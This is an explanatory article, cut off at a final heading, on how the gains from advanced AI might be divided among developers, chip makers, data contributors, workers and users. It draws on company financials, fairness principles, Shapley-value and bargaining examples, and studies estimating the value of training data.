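# Dividing the Gains from Advanced AI among Developers, Data Contributors and the Public

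## What are the gains from advanced AI, and who helps to produce them?

Dividing the gains from advanced AI is a problem in economics, ethics and public policy. If AI makes the world much richer, the new wealth will have to be divided among the companies that build AI, the people whose writing, art and labour trained it, and everyone else. Markets, courts and tax law already determine this division by default for current AI products.

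The size of the gains depends on how far the technology advances. AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is usually called transformative AI, and forecasters disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive. People are already arguing over how to divide the gains, because there are now AI companies, deals for training data and early proposals for public ownership.

### Surplus, profit and rent

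Suppose a user would pay up to $100 to have a task done. An AI company does it for $20, spending $12 on computing, electricity and staff time. Surplus is the value an activity creates beyond what its inputs would have earned elsewhere. If those inputs could have earned $12 in another use, the surplus is $88. The user keeps $80 of it and the company keeps $8. Economists call the user's share consumer surplus, the difference between the most she would have paid and what she did pay.

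That $8 also has to cover the cost of training the model. If that cost, spread over every task the model will ever do, comes to $5 a task, the profit is $3. Only part of the profit is rent, which means income above what is needed to keep an input in its present use. Investors who could earn $2 elsewhere on the same money will leave if they get less, so the rent is $1. In principle, a levy on that $1 should not change the company's decisions. A levy that takes much more will eventually discourage the investment that produces the surplus.

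The example leaves out whoever used to do the task. Suppose a freelancer charged $60 for it and can now earn $45 from other work in the same hours. Leaving training costs aside, the switch to AI makes the user $40 better off, the company $8 better off and the freelancer $15 worse off. The net gain is $33, and part of the user's gain is a transfer from the freelancer.

### Who supplies what

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply research, engineering and organisation, and their investors supply money that they may lose. Chip designers, of which NVIDIA is the most prominent, and cloud companies that rent out data centres supply computing power, or "compute". The remaining ingredient is data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, write the output of an economy as

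Y = f(K, L, D, A),

where K is capital (including the data centres), L is labour, D is data and A is technology. Standard growth models have no separate D. The two researchers add one because data behaves unlike the other inputs: ten companies can train on the same book at once without using it up, yet someone has to acquire the book first, often at considerable cost.

A data contributor is anyone whose writing, art, code, recordings, ratings or expert answers help to train or inform an AI system. Authors, musicians and programmers create works, and publishers and platforms such as Reddit sell access to them under the rights they hold or their terms of service. Of the 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 17 paid only these intermediaries. Annotators label and rate examples through platforms like Scale AI. Specialists write material to order through firms like Mercor,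 whose annualized revenue Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put at $450 million. Governments and universities supply much of the basic science and open collections such as the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. Users also contribute, because many services are free or cheap in exchange for the right to train on what people type.

Workers who lose income to AI have a different kind of claim, based on what they lose. One person can have both kinds of claim. For example, a translator's old translations may have trained the system that now undercuts her. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to an essay on AI wealth funds in the magazine Prospect. If they lost one per cent of that, the loss would be about $120 billion a year, more than the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the late-2026 pace.

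The values of these contributions cannot simply be added together, because a model needs both chips and data. Each supplier can therefore truthfully say that the whole surplus depends on it. Developers can replace some data with compute by generating synthetic examples, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas regard the amount of compute needed to replace a given amount of data as unknown. Game theorists have rules for splitting a joint product. The best known is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds.

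### Where the money goes at the end of 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). NVIDIA reported a very large operating profit for a quarter that ended a few weeks later.

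| Company | Quarterly revenue | Against a year earlier | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | almost 3 times | loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | about 12 times | loss of $0.6 billion (adjusted: profit of about $2.5 billion) |
| NVIDIA | $115.8 billion | about 2 times | profit of $77.5 billion |

The two developers' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partner sales. Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

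Developers pass much of what customers pay on to their suppliers. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts led to a loss in the third, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI also spent more than it earned in 2025, with $34 billion of spending against $13 billion of revenue, according to figures that Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, took from the Financial Times. Its net loss was larger than that gap, at around $38.5 billion, according to Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

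NVIDIA, by contrast, keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. Its net income for the quarter, $65.3 billion, was more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two are only some of its customers, and Prospect notes that NVIDIA also invests in AI companies that then spend the money on its chips, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Even so, the accounts suggest that the chip maker is more likely than the developers to be earning rent from AI on a large scale in 2026. In the earlier example, part of the $12 cost of serving the user is itself rent earned by a supplier.

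Shareholders in the developers have still done well, because investors expect profits that the developers have not yet made. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in its latest funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest IPO in history (Combs, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the company's value briefly rose above $2 trillion that day (CBS News, 2026). By early December the shares had closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, 2026). The form of a sharing scheme therefore matters. A scheme that took a percentage of operating profit would have collected nothing from either developer in the third quarter, while one that held shares, as the public wealth funds proposed in 2026 would, might already have large gains on paper.

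Users receive value that appears in no company's accounts. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates this value using online choice experiments that measured how much American adults would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by twelve months and 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year. An earlier newspaper article by two of the same economists, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the figure for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI at four leading companies.

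The totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. The median answer in March was only $11.40, and if every user had given that answer, the total would be about $16 billion. People also tend to ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, which raises such estimates. In a later update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026. The case that users already receive most of the gains therefore depends on trusting the most enthusiastic users' answers.

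### Why developers may keep little of it

Competition could give users most of the surplus, whatever the surveys show. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, so any company with the hardware can sell access to it for little more than the cost of computing. If an open-weight model does the $100 task slightly worse, producing a result worth $92 to the user, and a rival sells that result at its cost of $12, the user gains $80. The original developer then cannot charge more than $20 without losing her. Its $8 margin equals the gap in quality between the two models. If the gap narrows to $3, the price has to fall to $15, which no longer covers the cost of training. The surplus is nearly as large as before, but there is no profit left to tax or to pay royalties from.

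Some of this pressure is already visible. According to Nolan's account of Anthropic's filing, price reductions and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Dina lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons OpenAI's sales recovered.

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains the estimate for general readers. In his model an innovation lowers the cost of production, and the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit, which shrinks as others imitate the innovation. Using postwar data for the whole nonfarm business sector, he put the innovator's initial share at about 7 per cent and the rate at which it shrinks at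 about 20 per cent a year. Because society's gain lasts while the innovator's profit shrinks, the innovator's share of the total is far below 7 per cent. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, a permanent gain of $100 a year is worth about $1,111 today. A profit that starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20 per cent annually is worth about $24, or 2.2 per cent of that.

Nordhaus calculated that faster productivity growth in the "new economy" of the dot-com boom could have justified a $6 trillion rise in the value of its companies, close to the actual rise from 1995 to 2000, if entrepreneurs kept 90 per cent of the surplus. The postwar averages gave no reason to expect that they would. The same arithmetic gives a rough sense of scale for Anthropic. If its $1.5 trillion valuation were 2.2 per cent of the surplus from its products, that surplus would be worth about $68 trillion. Investors who paid that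 price must expect, perhaps wrongly, either gains on a transformative scale or a much larger share for the company than innovators have usually kept.

However, the 2.2 per cent is not a forecast for AI, because it averages a whole economy over half a century and so hides the rare dominant company. In that period, most rivals could also copy a product without first raising hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. Nordhaus's typical innovator lost a fifth of its advantage each year, but a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might lengthen its lead. NVIDIA's margins show that an innovator who controls a scarce input can keep much of the gain, at least for a time. The safer inference is that nobody should design a sharing scheme on the assumption that developers will have a large rent to share.

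### Promises made before the fortune exists

A promise to share a fortune costs a developer far less to make than to keep if the fortune arrives. A company that sees a 1 per cent chance of earning $1 trillion can pledge a tenth of the money at an expected cost of $1 billion, and the pledge may win it goodwill and recruits straight away. If the company does earn the trillion, keeping the pledge costs $100 billion, and it has already had the benefits. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when its maker has good reason to adopt it and later has good reason to drop it. Governments face the same temptation, because they want to promise investors a generous return before a model exists, but once the training money is spent they could tax away the whole $8 margin without stopping the service. A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep, or that others can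 force it to keep, when it falls due. A statement of purpose may fall short of that. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, but that duty does not fix an amount to be shared.

Any proposal for dividing the gains has to answer three questions. The first is what split is fair when so many people supplied something the others could not do without. The second is what split anyone can calculate when a model blends the work of millions. The third is what split the parties will honour once there is money to divide. A split can meet one of these tests and fail another. An equal payment to every citizen is easy to calculate, whether or not it is fair, while a payment based on each author's influence on a model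 might be fair but impossible to calculate.

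## What would make a division fair?

People who disagree about a fair division often disagree about which facts matter. In *Fair Distribution*, the economist Moulin retells an old story about four children and a flute that only one of them can have. One child has far fewer toys than the others (compensation), another cleaned and repaired the flute (reward), the third child's father owns it (exogenous rights), and the fourth knows how to play (fitness). Exogenous rights are rights that don't depend on who needs the thing or who will use it well. Arguments about the gains from AI use similar grounds, which fall under five principles.

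### Five principles

Those who favour reward by contribution believe that people should receive the value they add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* traces the modern form of this idea to John Locke, who argued that people deserve the products of their own toil. On this view, a lab and the novelists whose books it used have a claim on the revenue that a bystander lacks. Some philosophers would instead reward effort or the burdens people bear. Effort and added value can differ widely, since ten years of work on a dictionary of a rare language may add almost nothing to a model's revenue. Moulin points out that the fruits of two people's labour are easy to separate only when neither affects the other's results, and people fishing in the same lake do affect each other's. So do authors whose books trained the same model.

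Equal shares make most sense for wealth that nobody has a special claim to. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) describes a view on which publicly owned goods should be shared equally unless someone can justify giving some people more. Whether AI's gains are partly such a common inheritance is a separate question. The usual objection is that strict equality can make everyone poorer. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at 199 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would have to prefer the first, even though everyone in it is worse off.

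Giving priority to the worst off avoids that result because it depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent must choose between moving somewhere that would benefit a healthy child and moving somewhere that would benefit a disabled child substantially less. Nagel thinks benefiting the disabled child is more urgent, even though the benefit is smaller. John Rawls's difference principle is similar but stricter. It permits economic inequality only if it benefits the least advantaged as much as possible. AI developers could then become very rich if the prospect of riches is what gets the technology built and the poorest gain from it. G. A. Cohen objected that talented people often do not need the extra money to do the work, but get it because they can refuse to work for less.

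The argument for compensating people who lose is simple. In the earlier example of the $100 task, the user and the company together gained $48 and the freelancer lost $15. The winners could pay her the $15 and still be $33 ahead, so nobody would have to lose. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that people who take an unowned thing as their property must not leave those who can no longer use it worse off. His condition does not quite cover the freelancer, because she lost customers but can still use everything she used before. Successful products take customers from rivals all the time, and few people think the rivals are owed money. The freelancer's case is stronger if her own past work helped to train the system.

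Nozick's own principle supports free bargaining. He held that a distribution is just, whatever its pattern, if people acquired their holdings justly and then exchanged them voluntarily. Free bargaining respects consent and doesn't require an official to measure anyone's contribution. But people bargain from unequal positions, and Cohen argued that Nozick's principle lets the first person to claim a resource keep too much. Suppose someone takes over a public beach, charges $1 for entry and provides a clean-up that bathers value at $1. This meets Nozick's condition that the takeover leave nobody worse off, even if another organiser would have charged 50 cents. A lab that was first to copy the open web could defend its profits in the same way.

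Agreeing on one principle does not settle how much each party should get. Moulin imagines a pianist who earned $50,000 a year and a violinist who earned $100,000, who then form a duo that earns $210,000. If their old salaries are a good guide to what each contributes, they might divide the money in proportion, $70,000 and $140,000. They could also keep their old salaries and split the extra $60,000 equally, for $80,000 and $130,000. Or they could take $105,000 each, on the grounds that their contributions can't be separated.

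### A lab and two archives

Cooperative game theory studies how groups divide what they produce together and offers exact rules for doing so. It starts from the coalition value, v(S), the amount a group S could produce without the others. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it as what the group can be sure of winning regardless of what everyone else does. The simplest version assumes that members can pass money freely among themselves and measure its value on the same scale.

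Suppose a lab, L, can earn 20 by training a model on public-domain data. It earns 80 if it also has the data of either archive A or archive B, and 100 if it has both. The archives earn nothing without a lab. Because the archives partly duplicate each other, whichever joins first adds 60 to L's earnings and the second adds only 20.

Paying each participant what the group would lose if that participant left can require more money than there is to share. The group would lose 100 without L, 20 without A and 20 without B, so the payments would total 140, but only 100 is available. L's departure would destroy the value of the archives too, so this rule counts the same money more than once.

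Lloyd Shapley's solution was to imagine the participants joining a coalition one at a time and to credit each with its marginal contribution, the amount by which the coalition's value rises when it joins. Since there is no reason to favor one order of arrival over another, he averaged each participant's contribution over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | L adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
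| L, A, B | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| L, B, A | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| A, L, B | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| B, L, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| A, B, L | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, L | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |

For n players who together form the set N, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. A finds only L present in one order out of six and adds 60, and finds both L and B present in two orders out of six and adds 20. That gives 10 + 6.7 = 16.7.

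### Why the axioms leave only one answer

Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, and derived it from three axioms. Later writers, among them Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, usually state four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to exactly what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group receive the same payment.
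- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the group has two separate sources of income, each player's payment for both together is the sum of its payments for each.

The example shows why no other division satisfies all four. Additivity lets the players split the 100 into simpler pieces and divide each one separately. L earns 20 alone, and since the archives are null players in that piece, L keeps it. The 60 that L and A create together depends equally on both, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 30. The 60 that L and B create is divided the same way. These pieces add up to 140, which is 40 too much, because the archives overlap. The overlap occurs only when all three players are present, so each gives back a third of the 40, or 13.3. L ends with 20 + 30 + 30 − 13.3 = 66.7, and each archive with 30 − 13.3 = 16.7. Any other set of coalition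 values breaks into pieces in the same way.

Additivity is the hardest of the four to defend on moral grounds. Airiau's lecture notes, *The Shapley Value*, describe it as natural when players share the costs of separate services, but note that it assumes the games being added do not interact. A lab's chatbot and its coding tool may well interact, because revenue from one can pay for the other. However, *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that additivity can be replaced by strong positivity, which roughly means that a player whose marginal contributions do not fall should not be paid less.

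### What the parties would accept

A fair division may not last if some of the parties could do better by leaving. The core is the set of divisions under which no subgroup would do better on its own. L can earn 80 with either A or B, so neither archive can receive more than 20 of the 100, and L must receive at least 60. L could receive as much as the full 100, because the archives earn nothing without L and would gain nothing by leaving. The core includes the Shapley value, but it also includes a division that gives the archives nothing, which makes stability alone a weak test of fairness.

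A narrower prediction is possible when only two parties bargain. Suppose A and B form a union that licenses both archives together or neither. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which mentions talks between employers and trade unions as an application, assumes that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. It sets three conditions for the outcome. No other available deal should be better for both sides. Removing deals that the two sides would not have chosen should not change the outcome. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally.

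Nash proved that only one outcome meets these conditions, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Without a deal, L would have 20 and the union nothing, so if L receives x, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x). This is largest at x = 60, where each side gains 40. When both sides value each extra dollar equally, Nash's solution gives them equal gains in money, so the duo would split its extra $60,000 equally. Of Moulin's other two rules, dividing in proportion to what each side earns alone would give the union nothing, and equal division would give it 50.

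The union's 40 depends on its alternatives. If it could sell its data elsewhere for 10, it would get 45. Need would lower the union's payment, which conflicts with giving priority to the worst off. Suppose the union's members are poor, so the first few dollars matter most to them, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of the money they receive. The product of gains is then largest when the union gets 26.7 instead of 40, and L gets 73.3.

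### Unions and competing labs

The Shapley value also gives the union 40. With only two players, L adds 20 if it arrives first and 100 if it arrives second, so it receives the average, 60. As separate players, the archives received only 33.3 between them. They gain 6.7 by merging, although the data and revenue are unchanged, because L can no longer treat each archive as a substitute for the other.

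Merging does not always help. If each archive were useless without the other, so that L earned 20 with one or neither and 100 with both, they would receive 26.7 each, or 53.3 together, but as a union they would still get only 40. Separately, each archive can block the extra 80, so merging reduces their two vetoes to one.

Now suppose there is a second identical lab, and the archives again partly duplicate one another and belong to a union. Competition would force down the price of a model trained on public-domain data, so the labs can be sure of the 20 only if they act together. A lab that signs with the union can charge 80, the value of its model's advantage over the other lab's public-domain model. All three players together can earn 100. The union now adds nothing if it arrives first and 80 if it arrives second or third, so its Shapley value is 53.3.

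| Who bargains | Labs receive | Archives receive |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, two separate archives | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| One lab, archives in a union | 60 | 40 |
| Two rival labs, archives in a union | 46.7 (23.3 each) | 53.3 |

This last division is unstable because the union and one lab receive 76.7 between them but could earn 80 without the other lab. The union gets between 60 and 80 in the core of this game. The two labs would have good reason to merge, because a single lab facing the union would get 60 again. The shares therefore depend on how easily each party can be replaced and on how the parties group together. The four axioms don't determine either, since they apply only after someone has listed the players and their coalition values.

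Han and colleagues describe a rule, the Banzhaf value, under which two players' combined payment stays the same if they merge. It averages a player's marginal contribution over every possible group of the other players, counting each group equally. It gives each archive 20, so they receive 40 in total whether or not they merge. But it gives L 70, so the payments add up to 110. The Banzhaf value is the only rule that combines this merger property with symmetry, the null-player rule and additivity. Since it breaks efficiency, no rule can have all five properties. If a rule pays out exactly the money available and keeps the other three axioms, organising can change the shares.

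Shapley's 1967 paper shows how traders can gain as a group when some of them withdraw from a market. Each trader owns either a right-hand or a left-hand glove, and only pairs can be sold, for $1 each. With eight right gloves and seven left gloves, each right-glove owner has a Shapley value of about 34 cents, for a total of $2.73. If two of them withdraw, the market makes six pairs instead of seven, but the remaining six have Shapley values of about 62 cents each, or $3.70 in all. The six could compensate the two who left and still come out ahead. Writers who withhold their work from AI companies might raise their combined income in the same way, though the total gains would shrink. Shapley also found, in a model of farm production, that splitting small players into even smaller ones hardly changes the values. Adding or removing one blogger would likewise make little difference.

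His model of a landlord and many peasants is perhaps closer to a single lab with millions of contributors. The landlord's share depends on how the crop grows as more people work the land. If it grows with the square root of the number of workers, the landlord's Shapley value is about two thirds of the crop when there are many workers. A competitive labour market, which pays every worker what the last one adds, would leave him only half. Contributors who call for Shapley payments could therefore receive less than they would in a competitive market.

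### Is the Shapley value the fair rule?

Advocates of paying data contributors often treat the Shapley value as a standard of fairness. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose using it to divide royalties, calling it "a fair metric" of each party's contribution. The players in their scheme are the copyright owners, not the developer, and the baseline is a model trained only on public-domain data. They consider it reasonable for developers to keep part of the revenue, but their formula does not determine how much. It only divides the royalty pool, the part of AI revenue set aside for data contributors. In the example, A and B would each receive half the pool whether it held 10 or 80, whereas including the developer, L, as a player limits them to 33.3 in total.

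Shapley originally devised the formula, in his 1953 paper, to work out how much players should value the prospect of having to play a game, much as someone might price a lottery ticket. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, showed that the formula gives the right value only for players who are neutral towards both ordinary risk, which comes from chance, and strategic risk, which comes from dealing with other players. An author with no savings is unlikely to be neutral towards either, so the moral case for the formula has to come from its axioms.

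The most obvious problem is the null-player axiom, which gives a share of zero to anyone who adds nothing to any coalition. A freelancer who contributed no data and loses her income to AI would get nothing, however poor she is. Children and most people without internet access are in the same position. The principles of equal shares, priority and compensation would all give some of these people something.

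The formula also leaves out effort and cost. If A spent 18 assembling its archive and B spent 1, each would still receive 16.7. A would expect a loss and not take part, although its data would have added 20 to the total at a cost of 18. Payments also depend on luck, since A would receive 30 for the same archive if B had never existed.

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that has a fixed budget and does not know its contributors' costs. In one case, Shapley payments lead to no stable pattern of participation, because someone would always do better by joining or leaving. A simpler rule, which pays each contributor in proportion to what the platform would lose if they left, always has a stable pattern. When each contributor's cost is small compared with the budget, any such pattern secures at least roughly half the value that a fully informed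 buyer could get for the same money. This rule stays within the budget because the contributors partly duplicate one another, as A and B do, and the platform takes no share. Shapley payments have the same guarantee under a looser definition of stability, which allows contributors to keep changing their decisions as they learn.

Defenders of the Shapley value have a good reply to much of this. Any other way of rewarding contribution must give up at least one of its axioms, which means leaving money undistributed or promising more than there is, paying identical contributors differently, paying for contributions that add nothing, or letting pay depend on how an accountant divides the revenue. Costs can be included in the coalition values if someone can verify them, and need can be left to taxes and public services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who think income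 should follow desert usually do something similar, applying their principles only to working adults and leaving basic needs to other rules.

The reply succeeds against rival formulas for rewarding contribution, but it does not show that contribution should decide how the total is split between contributors and everyone else. It also does not examine the coalition values, which depend on law as well as technology. The example assumed that L needed the archives' consent. If the law let L train without permission on copies it already had, L could earn 100 alone. The archives would become null players and receive nothing, although their data would be just as useful as before. All four axioms hold in both cases, so they cannot show whether the law should require consent.

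## How much of the value comes from contributors' data and labour?

The example of the lab and the two archives used invented coalition values. Splitting real revenue requires an estimate of what developers could earn without the people who supply their data. Some researchers estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the training text again, and others train models without part of the text and see what gets worse. The wages that AI companies pay for new data provide a third kind of evidence. The estimates range from almost nothing to thousands of times the cost of training a model.

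### One contributor and a million

Suppose a model trained on the writing of n people earns 100n/(n + 1,000) million dollars. With a million contributors, it earns $99.9 million. If one of them withdraws, earnings fall by about 10 cents. If half withdraw, earnings fall by about $100,000, and if all withdraw, the model earns nothing. If the developer paid each of the million contributors the 10 cents lost when one withdraws, it would pay out about $100,000 in total.

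This curve flattens quickly, as it would if each new contributor mostly repeated what others had written. If earnings rose with the square root of the number of contributors, as the crop did in Shapley's farm model, the same rule would pay the contributors half the revenue. Their share therefore depends heavily on how quickly each addition of data becomes less valuable.

Data is also hard to price because it is non-rival, meaning that many labs can use it at once. Suppose a handbook costs $6,000 to write and ten labs would each gain $1,000 by training on it. The handbook is worth writing, but no single lab would pay for it. A licence fee of $600 per lab would cover the cost, but it would shut out a university group that would gain only $200, even though giving the group access would cost nothing. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher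 Tonetti argue that society gains when many firms use the same data, but a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear that a rival will use it to overtake the firm. Consumers who own their data have more reason to sell it widely. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point to a more practical obstacle: buyers cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and anyone who examines it can copy it.

### The cost of writing it all again

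*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The estimate is based on word count and ignores quality. It assumes writers produce 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a novel.

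Even at that rate, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model in the study. The ratio is 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Many recent datasets would cost more than $10 billion. Of the ten companies whose datasets Kandpal and Raffel compared with annual revenue, eight had datasets that would cost more than a tenth of their revenue, and three had datasets that would cost more than all of it. Kandpal and Raffel chose their assumptions to keep the estimate low. For example, their method prices the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, while its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing.

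However, these figures measure the effort of writing the text, not the value it adds. The ratio for DeepSeek-V3 also depends on the cost of training. If the same run had cost half as much, the ratio would have been 12,000, although the text would have been worth no more. And because labs can train on the same text without using it up, ten labs that do so should not each owe the full cost of writing it. Most of the writers also had other reasons to write, and many earned money from their work at the time.

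Kandpal and Raffel discuss a further objection. If a software engineer reads a blog post, uses it to speed up her company's product and gets a raise, few people would think she owes the blogger part of the raise. The comparison is weaker for a commercial model that can take over the blogger's work.

Replacement cost is more useful as a ceiling, because a developer has no reason to pay contributors more than it would cost to get equally useful text some other way. For OpenAI, which spent $34 billion in 2025, a ceiling of $10 billion would be high but not absurd.

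### Training without part of the text

A more direct method is to train models that differ only in their data and compare them. Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library for an early test of this kind because it wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which used models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. One model learned from a base collection of 40 billion words, and another from 82 billion words that included copyrighted books and newspapers.

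Across 28 tasks, the second model scored 6.7 per cent higher on average. Extra training on newspapers raised the base model's scores by 6.4 per cent, and extra training on non-fiction books raised them by 3.2 per cent. Fiction lowered them by 1.4 per cent but made the model's writing more varied. Some of these gains may simply come from the longer training.

The copyrighted text made very little difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained extensively, mostly in English. Mistral 7B may have been trained on so much text that more hardly helped, or its training data may already have included similar books and newspapers. The researchers could not tell which, because the model's developer had not disclosed exactly what was in the data.

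A later test in English found smaller effects. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which amounted to 8 per cent of the text. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the full and the filtered collections. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered collection averaged 42.8, which is no real difference. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6. They think other sources, including sites that republish news articles, made up for the missing text.

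Medicine was an exception. The team took a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and added the blocked medical sites back late in its training. The model's score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on facts about public health and science rose from 44.5 to 46.9.

In the general test, both models learned from the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens, so other pages replaced those the filter removed. The result shows that particular publishers are easy to replace while substitutes are plentiful. Fan and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently and that the gap could widen as more sites opt out. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports that filtering its web data in much the same way removed more text in English than in other languages.

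Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, set a stricter limit and used only public-domain or openly licensed text. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources and trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests and was especially good at coding. It lagged on some tests of common sense. Doing well on one of these, HellaSwag, seems to depend on text from personal blogs, hobby pages and sports sites, which is scarce in the collection.

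Comma's closest competitors were models from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. The Common Pile is too small to supply that many tokens without heavy repetition, since Comma's 2-trillion-token training run already used some sources 16 times.

Comma's results suggest that developers of small models could manage without the work of most people who have not given permission. This does not mean that contributors add little, because a language model built without any human writing would presumably be worth nothing. People also wrote the Common Pile, which includes Wikipedia articles, open-source code, scientific papers and answers from the Stack Exchange forums.

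Test scores are also hard to convert into money. In the $100 task example, the developer's margin equalled the gap in quality between its model and the open-weight alternative. Two extra points on a medical test might be worth almost nothing, or they might determine which company's model hospitals buy.

### What labs pay for new data

AI companies have to pay people to create data that does not exist yet. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for annotation around the world in 2023. In December 2026 the median advertised rate was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, based on 3,262 rates across 49 platforms. The two sources cover different jobs and countries, so they do not show how much pay has risen. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train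 Models* (2026). Pay varies greatly even within a field. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

High hourly rates do not guarantee a steady income. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who lost her content marketing work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more and eventually joined a project at Mercor. She wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced it was over.

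Wages like these mostly reflect what else the workers could do with their time. A lawyer's hour of work might improve a product that thousands of law firms use, but she will be paid roughly what another lawyer would accept. Mercor's annualized revenue of $450 million is less than 0.5% of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, although Mercor is only one of many suppliers.

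Labs pay $50 an hour for new answers but, apart from some licensing deals, usually pay nothing for equally good answers posted on a forum years ago. The people who wrote those posts have already done the work and cannot threaten to stop. Kandpal and Raffel price one dataset at $10 billion by assuming a wage of $3.85 an hour. At $50 an hour, it would cost about $130 billion.

### Data as labour

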